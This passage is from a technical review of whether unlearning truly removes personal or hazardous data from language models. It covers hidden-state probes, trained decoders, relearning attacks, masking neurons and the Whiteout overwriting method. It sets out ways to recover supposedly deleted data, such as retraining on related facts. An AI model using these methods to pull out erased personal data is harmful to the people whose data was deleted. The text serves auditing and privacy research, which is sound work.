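A probe trained on the Apache and BSD licenses can't recognize the MIT License by its words, so it must rely on a feature that memorized texts share. That feature could still be stylistic, since real licenses may differ consistently from paraphrases.

Two comparisons help to rule this out. In the first, the researchers shuffle the training labels, and accuracy falls to about 50%. In the second, they train the probe to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model has memorized. In the middle layers, this probe is right about 70% of the time on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B, so much of what looks like memorization is just a difference between texts. The researchers subtract this second result at each layer $d$:

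$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs. paraphrase}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs. paraphrase}}(d)$$

### How much of the gap comes from memorization

The gap was positive in all three types of model, in percentage points:

| Model | Weights | Average gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 34.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 19.1 | 44.9 |
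| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 29.7 | 47.1 |

In four Pythia models with up to one billion weights, the average gap stayed between 27 and 33 points.

These averages overstate the effect. A copy of Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorized anything, had an average gap of 18.8 points, compared with 32.3 for the trained model on the same seven texts. More than half of the average gap may therefore come from the texts and the architecture. The middle layers provide better evidence, because with random weights the gap was largest in the first layer and had disappeared by the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 64.3 points after the fourth of six layers.

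The researchers repeated the test with 30 passages they had found in Pythia's training data. The gap peaked at 41.3 points, so the effect doesn't depend on a handful of licenses or on guessing which texts the model had seen.

It is less clear that the probe would work on personal data. Licenses and other boilerplate appear on the web far more often than Joan Pellworth's email signature, which appears in a few hundred messages. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret until it gave the secret's tokens an average probability above 99%. A probe trained on naturally memorized texts scored only 50% to 52% on this secret. Training the probe on other fine-tuned secrets didn't help. The probe can miss a string that the model recites perfectly, so a negative result is not evidence of removal.

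### The probe doesn't read the mechanism that recites

A probe of this kind reads one direction in the hidden state. If $\hat w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers can delete it with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Doing this after layer 4 of Pythia-70M cut the gap there from 64.3 to 16.1 points. But the model kept reciting, and the average probability of each token fell by at most about 11%. The direction seems to accompany memorization without being needed for recitation.

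Rupa and Andy use this result to explain how an edit can stop the recitation without removing the signal. The result also limits what an auditor can infer from the signal. If a model can recite without the signal, the signal may also remain in a model that can no longer recite under any attack.

### What editing and imitation leave behind

The researchers built a four-layer transformer with about 800,000 weights to compare methods under controlled conditions. They trained it to recite an injected secret, such as "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492". A probe for the secret still scored 100% after each of five published unlearning methods. They used another version for tests on unseen texts, which had memorized the continuations of nine prefixes, with nine other prefixes for comparison.

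MEMIT made this model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 1.40 to 1.90, but hardly affected the probe.

The researchers then tried imitation. They trained a second network, the teacher, on the same 18 prefixes but with new random continuations each time, so it had no fixed continuations to memorize. Next they trained the memorizing model to match the teacher's output probabilities, without showing it the memorized continuations again. This lowered the probability of the memorized text to about 0.003%. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each depth.

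| Model | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% | 73.9% | 88.3% | 100% | 100% |
| After MEMIT | 65.6% | 73.9% | 86.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| After imitation | 65.6% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| Teacher | 66.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 58.9% | 53.3% |

The teacher is the reference model because it learned the same prefixes but never memorized the continuations. Its highest score, 66.1%, comes from the input vectors, where the probe can only be reading the tokens. Comparing the two models' highest scores (92.2% and 66.1%) therefore understates the difference between them. After layer 4, the imitating model scores 91.7% and the teacher 53.3%.

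This is strong evidence that a model can match a clean model's output without matching its hidden states. The result might be expected, because the training rewarded only matching outputs and started from a model that had already memorized the text. Three training steps were enough to undo other edits to the testbed.

### Training the model against its own probe

Rupa and Andy's method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), tries to remove the signal by making memorized texts and their paraphrases look the same to the probe. At each chosen layer, it adds the penalty

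$$\big(\hat w_d^{\top}\,[h_d^{\text{memorized}} - h_d^{\text{paraphrase}}]\big)^2$$

to the training error. The model can keep all other differences between the two hidden states, which should limit the damage. Because the direction moves as the model changes, the researchers train a new probe every 25 steps on Pythia-70M. A second term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

On Pythia-70M, PGA reduced the average probability of each memorized token by a factor of about 26 and kept 88.6% of the model's performance at predicting text. Refusal training reduced the probability by a factor of only about 3 and kept 79.4% of the performance. Isotropic alignment, which penalizes the whole difference between the hidden states, suppressed recitation much less for the same loss of performance.

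PGA also appeared to defeat the probe. The probe's accuracy after layer 4 fell from 100% to 18.9% on the four-layer model, and its accuracy on Pythia-70M fell to 0% in one test. An earlier version of the paper presented such scores as successes, but the latest version explains why they aren't.

### Why a score of 0% can be a perfect score

Suppose an auditor tests a probe on ten texts, five of which the model has memorized. A probe with no information would get about five right. The auditor's probe labels every memorized text "new" and every new text "memorized", so its accuracy is 0%, but an attacker who swaps the labels gets all ten right. The attacker needs only a few texts of known status to find out that the labels are reversed.

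Rupa and Andy therefore report the orientation-corrected accuracy:

$$\text{acc}^{\pm} = \max(\text{acc},\ 1-\text{acc})$$

The correction changes the 18.9% to 81.1% and the 0% to 100%. The researchers checked ten configurations on the four-layer model, and the correction changed the results for only the three trained with PGA. Their highest corrected scores ranged from 77.8% to 81.1%. Isotropic alignment, the less selective method, hid the signal better on this measure, scoring 69.4%, which is closer to the teacher's 66.1%.

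The correction also raises the scores that probes can get by chance. With ten texts, random guessing gives an average corrected accuracy of about 62%, and taking the best of several layers raises it further. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels 200 times on Pythia-70M, the best corrected score from layers 2 to 6 was above 92.9% in 5% of the shuffles. A best-layer score of 90% would therefore be consistent with chance.

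Scores near 0% may also be misleading because leaving out one text at a time can produce them even if the probe would be useless on any other text. Suppose three memorized texts differ from their paraphrases by +2, −1 and −1 along some direction, and the probe uses the average of the two pairs it was trained on. For the first pair, the training average is −1, so the probe predicts the wrong sign. For each of the others, the average is +0.5, which is also wrong. The probe scores 0%, but the three differences add up to zero, so a probe trained on all three pairs would have no basis for classifying a fourth text. PGA pushes the differences towards this kind of balance. Testing the probe on memorized texts that were not used in the alignment would show whether the reversed signal generalizes.

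### What stronger probes still found

PGA constrains only the direction that its own probe reads, and an attacker can train a different probe. On Pythia-70M, stronger probes still reached a corrected accuracy of 97.9% after PGA, so the method had not removed the signal.

A variant of PGA applies the penalty to the average hidden state over all tokens instead of the last token's. It brought a new linear probe down to chance in the middle layers, but did more damage to the model. Stronger probes still reached 78.9% and 92.9%. If the threshold of 92.9% applies to these probes too, neither score clearly shows whether the signal survived.

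After the MEMIT edit, the researchers also tried deleting directions from the four-layer model's hidden states. Deleting 30 directions at every depth lowered the probe's highest score to 65.6%, about the same as the teacher's, but raised perplexity to 8.67, six times the original model's.

The signal seems to lie outside the parts of the model responsible for recitation. When the researchers applied the alignment to only the three of 32 attention heads that mattered most for recitation, the model stopped reciting without any increase in perplexity, but the probe still scored between 83% and 89%.

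### From recognizing a number to reading it

A probe that responds to Pellworth's identity number shows at most that the model recognizes the number. To read the number, an attacker would have to decode it from the hidden states that follow "Joan Pellworth's identity number is". To extract it in usable form, the attacker would have to produce all nine digits within a reasonable number of guesses.

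A probe that recognizes memorized text could be enough for an attacker with a short list of candidates, but not for one who has to search every possible number. If the probe wrongly flagged one number in a thousand, it would flag about a million of the billion possible numbers.

Some evidence suggests that a trained decoder can recover forgotten answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave each layer its own copy of the model's final vocabulary matrix and trained it to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested on the rest. One question about a news article asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, depending on which of three unlearning methods was used, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct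 year, 2005, for all three.

The decoders also found information that simpler probes had missed. RMU, a method that pushes the hidden states for unwanted text away from their usual values, had done well against linear probes on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The trained decoders, which wrote out full answers, recovered considerably more than the linear probes had.

These results are less conclusive about deletion than the example suggests. The forgotten questions from TOFU cover 20 of its invented authors, with 20 questions each, so a random split would train the decoder on about 16 answers about each author it is tested on. Some of the remaining answers may be predictable from those. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder results for a retrained reference model. The unlearned models had also only partly stopped answering short questions about the news articles. Their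 outputs scored 39 to 53, compared with 64 for the original model.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained a model to resist their decoders, much as PGA does with a linear probe. In the stag-party example, the decoder then returned "2 Silicon Valley techies". The training made answers harder to decode at a few layers but did little to stop the model from revealing them in ordinary sampling. Across 64 sampled replies to each question about the invented authors, its leakage score was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original.

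### Whether a probe's score predicts extraction

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared a probe-based score with the success of actual attacks. Their audit measures what the original and unlearned models both reveal about whether a text belongs to the data to be forgotten, but not what they reveal about what the text says.

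The audit trains one probe on the original model's final hidden states ($X_1$) and one on the unlearned model's ($X_2$), and requires them to make the same predictions. The residual information is

$$I_{\cap} = H(Y) - \min_{f_1 = f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y\mid X_1) + H_{f_2}(Y\mid X_2)\big]$$

where $Y$ records whether the text is in the forgotten set, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about this beforehand, and the other terms are the probes' prediction errors. If half the texts are in the set, the maximum is one bit. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the invented authors. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

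| Method | Residual (bits) | Removed (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the data had a residual of 0.002 bits. For comparison, a probe that is right 86% of the time on a balanced set provides about 0.41 bits of information, and one that is right 67% of the time provides about 0.08. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma 9B and Qwen 7B, and results for two smaller models were similar. The study did not test ROME or MEMIT.

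The amounts are less reliable than the order of the methods. The audit defines residual and removed information so that they add up to what the original model reveals. The sum should therefore be the same for every method, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, so the estimation error may be as large as many of the differences between methods.

Goel and colleagues then tried to reverse the unlearning by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless samples and, separately, by removing a direction associated with refusing from its hidden states. Across models, the residual score correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71 and with the success of removing the direction at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated less strongly in every comparison, at 0.24 to 0.51.

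A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success, and one of 0.45 for about a fifth. The score could help a developer choose which unlearned models to test further, but Pellworth can't use it to determine whether an attack would recover her number. A low score is also weak evidence that a model is safe. RMU had the lowest residual in this audit, but when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on a different model and dataset, RMU leaked more than it had seemed to.

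Goel and colleagues also use the two probes as a filter. The model declines to answer when both probes indicate with high confidence that a question concerns forgotten data. The filter improved measured forgetting for all five methods with little loss of general ability. But it needs the original model's hidden states for every question, so the developer would have to keep running the model that still contains the data.

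## Bringing deleted data back with a little training

Further training can bring deleted data back even if the attacker doesn't have that data. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn several hundred facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained model did at least 88% as well as a model that had never unlearned anything. A more recent method, which overwrites private values with false ones, has resisted this kind of attack so far.

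Researchers call this attack relearning. It works on downloaded weights, and an attacker could also try it through the fine-tuning services that companies such as OpenAI sell for hosted models. How to interpret a result depends on the text used for retraining.

### Training on the target, on other deleted data or on unrelated text

Suppose the developer has deleted the identity numbers of 100 people, including Joan Pellworth's.

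The simplest test is to train the edited model on her number and count the steps until the model reproduces it. An attacker couldn't use this test without already having the number. The step count is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because any model can learn a nine-digit number from scratch. If the edited model needs 3 steps and a model that never saw the number needs 40, the edited model has probably kept some information about it. If both need 3, the test is uninformative. Deeb and Roger criticize relearning speed because it is usually measured without such a baseline.

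A better test is to train the model on the other 99 numbers and then ask for hers. The numbers are random, so training on the other 99 can't teach the model hers. If the model produces it, the number must have been in the weights. Email addresses are less suitable, because 99 addresses of the form first.last@example.org would teach a model to write hers from her name alone. When testing with email addresses, the tester should also give the same training to a model that never saw them, for comparison.

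The attacker could also train the model on unrelated text, such as recipes or general instructions. If this brought the number back, it would be clear evidence that the edit had suppressed the number rather than erased it, and a customer could cause the same leak by accident. If the number didn't come back, that would be only weak evidence that it was erased, because learning to predict recipes doesn't specifically require undoing the edit.

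### Related text and similar sentences

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on text loosely related to the deleted material. After training on public medical articles, a model again gave out harmful knowledge about bioweapons. After training on general wiki information about the Harry Potter books, a model recited memorized passages word for word. The second result is stronger evidence that the deleted material had been suppressed rather than removed, because a summary of a novel contains few of its exact sentences, while medical articles could teach a model some of the relevant biology again.

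*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays only a limited role in bringing deleted data back, and that similar sentence structure matters more. If so, personal data may be especially exposed, because records tend to repeat the same few forms. A company that fine-tuned an edited model on its own staff directory would be training it on hundreds of sentences like "Joan Pellworth's email address is", and might restore deleted data by accident.

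The proposed remedy is to vary the structure of the sentences used for unlearning. This made relearning from harmless text less effective, sped up the unlearning and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

### Facts that don't give each other away

Deeb and Roger used independent facts in their test. Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980, for example, doesn't help anyone work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. They split each dataset into five groups of 157 facts and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

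The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and test used multiple-choice questions. One dataset covered twentieth-century events, another general exam questions, and a third biology and cybersecurity knowledge that could be misused.

Their standard for removal is close to the retrained reference model. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method, removal requires

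$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights what the answer had been. They estimate how far a method falls short with the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

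Both accuracies are measured on the fifth group. If the original model scored 80%, a model that guesses randomly among four options would still have a rate of about 31%.

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Retraining still recovered much of the deleted knowledge even when stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

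The results were quite different for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. A model that had never learned these birth years reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a 35% recovery rate means about 35% accuracy, which is within the margin of error of 31.2%. By this test, gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have come close to removing the data.

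Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are easier to delete than facts learned in pretraining because fine-tuning stores them more superficially. Ashuach and colleagues suggested much the same after testing REVS.

Despite the low recovery on birthdays, the test can detect hidden ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the information had to be intact in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the deleted birthdays from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

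The test is sensitive to flaws in the data, though. An early version of the birthday dataset gave a few names two different birthdays, and with that version, retraining did recover the deleted information. The result changed after the researchers replaced the duplicates.

Retraining on some facts reveals others only if a common mechanism hides them all, which is a weakness of the attack that matters for targeted edits. Deeb and Roger expect that their attack might fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, even though the information was still there.

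### A secret that returns in one to three steps

Rupa and Andy measured how quickly their four-layer test model relearned a secret after edits to particular parts of the model. They trained the edited model on the secret itself until it gave the secret a probability above 90%.

| Weights edited | Steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2 |
| Attention value matrix | 1 |
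| Feed-forward block | 3 |
| Attention value matrix and feed-forward block | 3 |
| Input vectors | 2 |

In another test, three networks trained on background text that didn't contain the secret. The original model still gave the secret a probability of 99.998% after the first step. The edited model stayed below 0.26% for all fifty steps, and a network that started with random weights stayed below 1.6%.

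These results are compatible, since both would be expected whether the edit had removed the secret or only suppressed it. Training on the secret directly raises its probability, whether or not any trace of it survived the edit. Training on background text teaches the model to predict that text, which it can do without regaining the ability to produce the secret.

Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one training step was never removed. The step counts alone can't establish this, because the table doesn't include a model trained on the same background text without the secret. A network this small might learn a short string in three steps even if it had never seen it. The original model already recited the secret, yet its step count is two, so differences of a step or two probably mean little. Their probe could still detect the secret after the edit, which is better evidence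 that it was suppressed rather than removed.

Training on other deleted items could have settled the question, but this test model had only one secret.

### Neurons that mask an answer

In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining on some facts revived others, which suggests that unlearning had added something that hid them all. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for it inside the model. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer $y$ to a question $x$:

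$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's value, and the second factor is how fast the answer's probability changes with that value. Neurons in this study include the numbers computed inside attention as well as those in the feed-forward layers. A neuron supports the answer if its $A$ is positive and works against the answer if its $A$ is negative.

Training can make an answer less likely by reducing the positive contributions to it or adding negative ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that the contributions to Pellworth's number add up and later training happens to halve the negative ones. The figures in this table are invented.

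| Model | Positive | Negative | Total | Total after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | −1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Support reduced | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Support masked | 8 | −8 | 0 | 4 |

The last two models behave the same until someone trains them further. Then the masked number comes back, because its support was never touched.

Yang and colleagues found that the unlearning methods they examined worked mostly by masking. Negative contributions generally grew by more than positive ones shrank. The masking neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention (query and key) that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. Masking may therefore work by cutting the link between a name and the information stored about that person.

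### Training without the mask

The researchers' own method, SSIUU, discourages masking. It starts from gradient difference and adds a penalty to the training error at each step $t$:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}^-}\big(A_i^{(t-1)} - A_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

The set $\mathcal{I}^-$ contains the weights that currently lower the answer's probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For speed, the penalty uses the contributions of individual weights, not neurons. Because the penalty holds the negative contributions steady, training has to lower the answer's probability by reducing the positive ones.

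They tested it on facts about celebrities that the models had learned in their original training, such as which country Donald Trump is from. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model on 10% or 30% of the deleted facts, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions and responses from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B then correctly answered questions about the other deleted facts.

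| Method | After 10% of the facts | After 30% | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| DPO (preference for refusals) | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Only about 33 facts were deleted, so the 10% in the first column is about three facts. After gradient ascent, training on those few brought back more than two thirds of the others. KLUE trains only a selected 10% of the feed-forward neurons, but this restriction didn't prevent relearning.

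Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. None of the Llama scores after training on ordinary instructions is above that level. Yang and colleagues describe these results as recovery too, but their Llama figures don't support that. Qwen 2.5 provides better evidence, because training on ordinary instructions raised its accuracy to 63.6% after gradient ascent. With so few facts tested, one answer changes a score by at least three percentage points.

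The low scores for SSIUU show that retraining changed few of the model's answers, but they don't prove that SSIUU removed the data. The researchers tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answers would score zero.

A logit lens test provides more direct evidence. It compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a random wrong one at each layer. A model without the knowledge should favor the correct answer about half the time. After gradient difference, some later layers favored it only about 20% of the time, so an attacker could usually have found the correct answer by picking the less likely option. After SSIUU, the rate was close to half.

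SSIUU did less well on TOFU's invented authors. After retraining on 10% of the deleted answers, its replies to the other deleted questions had a 31.8% word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 43.7% to 88.0% for the other methods. The answer to a different question overlaps with the correct one by 19.7% on average, so some of the deleted data may have survived. But the deleted set had only 40 questions, and several concerned the same author, so some of the overlap may come from what the model learned in retraining. Giving the same retraining to a model never trained on the deleted answers would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

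The protection lowers accuracy somewhat. On the celebrity data, Llama's accuracy on facts it was meant to keep fell from 89.2% to 84.7%, still higher than with any of the other methods.

### When prompts fail and retraining succeeds

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found models in which retraining restored deleted material, although adversarial prompts, jailbreaks, lower-precision weights and five worked examples in the prompt had all failed to do so. A developer who tested such a model only with prompts, even many of them, could wrongly conclude that the data was gone.

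In the main experiments, the open model Yi-6B unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code. The table shows its accuracy at three learning rates after 100 deletion requests in a row, each carried out with gradient ascent. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the deleted text and 65.5% on other text.

| Learning rate | Deleted text, unlearned | Deleted text, retrained | Other text, unlearned | Other text, retrained |
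|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model looked ruined but recovered completely. At the highest rate, it really was ruined.

This retraining used the deleted text, so the model could have learned that text afresh. Its final accuracy on it was slightly higher than before the unlearning. But the other text wasn't part of the retraining, and accuracy on it still rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the ability to predict it must have survived the unlearning. The model could hardly predict anything before the retraining, which also helps to explain why the prompts failed, since no wording is likely to get a useful answer out of such a model.

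Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if retraining restores the deleted knowledge, and catastrophic if other knowledge collapses too. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues didn't find that combination in their main experiments, where retraining on even 10% of the deleted text restored performance.

One apparent exception was WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the deleted text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised accuracy only to 31.5%. In a second run with milder unlearning, training on text that the model was meant to keep raised accuracy on the deleted text from 37.8% to 46.9%.

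Neither run used any of the deleted text for retraining, so the attack was weaker than the one that succeeded in the main experiments. Accuracy on other text also fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. The researchers call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

Changes in the hidden states gave an early sign of whether a model would recover. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state had moved along the original model's two main directions of variation. The distance was about 10 to 12 in the two recoverable cases and 133 in the unrecoverable one. A developer could treat a small distance as a warning that a model's apparent forgetting is reversible, but a large distance may only mean that the model is broken.

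### Overwriting a private value with a false one

Whiteout takes a different approach. The developer trains the model to give a particular false answer and never trains directly against the true one. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, set out three steps:

1. Choose a false value. For a birthday, this is a random valid date. An email address gets an invalid domain, and a home address must be one that automated checks confirm doesn't exist.
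2. Have the model write about ten varied sentences that state the false value as fact.
3. Fine-tune the model on these sentences in the ordinary way.

The method works because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. If training gives the false value a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, the true value can have at most $\varepsilon$. Ha and colleagues use this bound to prove that overwriting also lowers the probability of the original answer, so the method doesn't need a separate term for forgetting.

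The bound does not guarantee that the data has been removed. If a model gives a false identity number a probability of 99%, Pellworth's real number could still have a probability of 1%, which is ten million times the one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it at random.

In practice, Whiteout did much better than the bound requires. The researchers tested it on the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 21 public figures and 29 invented people. If a model didn't already give a value consistently, they fine-tuned it until the value appeared in at least 80% of replies. After Whiteout, none of six open models revealed a protected value in 100 replies to direct questions about it, and indirect questions failed too. The test was strict, counting an email or home address as leaked if it was within four character changes of the real one.

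Ten sentences were enough even for values taught with 1,000 training examples. A value taught with 10,000 examples needed 100 sentences.

### Trying to undo the overwriting

Ha and colleagues also attacked Whiteout with relearning. After protecting five people's data, they retrained the model on the true values for four of them until it answered every question about those four correctly. None of the three models tested ever recovered the fifth person's value.

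A second attacker knew the exact false sentences and the learning rate, and used gradient ascent to make the model forget them. This attack also had a 0% success rate, and the model produced gibberish when asked for the private value.

The researchers argue that relearning fails because it isn't the reverse of overwriting. That may be right, but Deeb and Roger's experiment with wrong answers also used a form of overwriting, and retraining still recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining.

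Several differences could explain the contrast. Whiteout trains on a single false value, while Deeb and Roger trained on every wrong option. Their attacker had 628 other facts to train on, while the attacker in Whiteout had four values. Most of the private values in Whiteout also came from fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger recovered little fine-tuned data after training on wrong answers. A more demanding test would be to protect several hundred birthdays that a model had learned in pretraining, then retrain the model on most of them.

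The attempt to erase the false sentences was also limited. The gibberish suggests that the training went too far, and the attacker tried only Whiteout's learning rate. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, after trying a wide range of training settings.

A membership inference test, which estimates whether a model has seen a text, provides better evidence for Whiteout. For three models, the test compared the true birthdays of five protected people with 500 random values that the models had never seen. Before Whiteout, the true birthdays scored far above all 500. Afterwards, they scored about the same as the average random value, as they would if the models had never learned them.

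One published example is less reassuring. The protected birthday was August 8, 1981, and afterwards the model gave August a probability of 0.14%. The five most likely months had 94% between them, so the other seven averaged nearly 0.9%, well above August's probability. Inverse greedy decoding looks for unusually unlikely answers like this. A single case may be chance, but an auditor could easily check more birthdays.

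### What Whiteout costs and what remains untested

Protecting one value in GPT-4o-mini with Whiteout and testing the result cost about $0.14. Scores on general benchmarks changed by at most a few percentage points in nearly every case, even in the smaller models with 500 protected birthdays.

The main drawback is that the model states something false about a real person. More than 80% of its replies matched the planted value exactly. An attacker who looks up the address and finds that it doesn't exist may guess that the person asked for protection. The same technique can spread misinformation, since five sentences were enough to change the address that Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 gave for the White House. A provider would need to check who is making a request and what they want to change.

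Ha and colleagues tested many other attacks, including jailbreaks, repeated requests for a different answer and quantizing the weights to 4 bits, and all failed. But they report no tests with the logit lens, trained probes, unusual token splits or retraining on unrelated text. They also didn't test whether comparing the weights before and after the edit would reveal who had asked for protection.

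The logit lens is the most important of these omissions, because it still recovered about 99% of the true CounterFact answers after ROME had replaced them with false ones in GPT-J. Whiteout may change the model more deeply than ROME, because its training can affect many layers. Until someone checks those layers for the data, it is unclear whether Whiteout removes it or hides it unusually well.

### Relearning after a targeted edit

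Most of this evidence comes from studies that fine-tuned models to unlearn or overwrite data, including those by Deeb and Roger, Xu and colleagues, Ha and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues. KLUE and WAGLE are closer to targeted edits because they train only selected weights. Rupa and Andy's step counts come from edits to chosen parts of a network, but their table doesn't include MEMIT. None of these studies retrained a model after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or REVS.

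The results may not carry over. ROME's correction responds mainly to one person's key, so training on other people's numbers might leave Pellworth's correction in place. A failed attack would then be weak evidence about whether her number was still in the weights. MEMIT computes one joint correction for everybody, so retraining on some people's data seems more likely to weaken it for the rest.

A fairly small experiment could test whether MEMIT erases data or only suppresses it. Researchers could train a model on random nine-digit numbers for 100 invented people, delete all the numbers with MEMIT, retrain the model on 80 of them and try to extract the other 20. They would do the same with a reference model that had never seen any of the numbers. With 20 guesses per person, the chance of guessing even one of the 20 numbers by luck is about 1 in 2.5 million, so a single success would be strong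 evidence of suppression. Mixing the numbers into the pretraining data would make the test more realistic, since data added by fine-tuning seems easier to delete.
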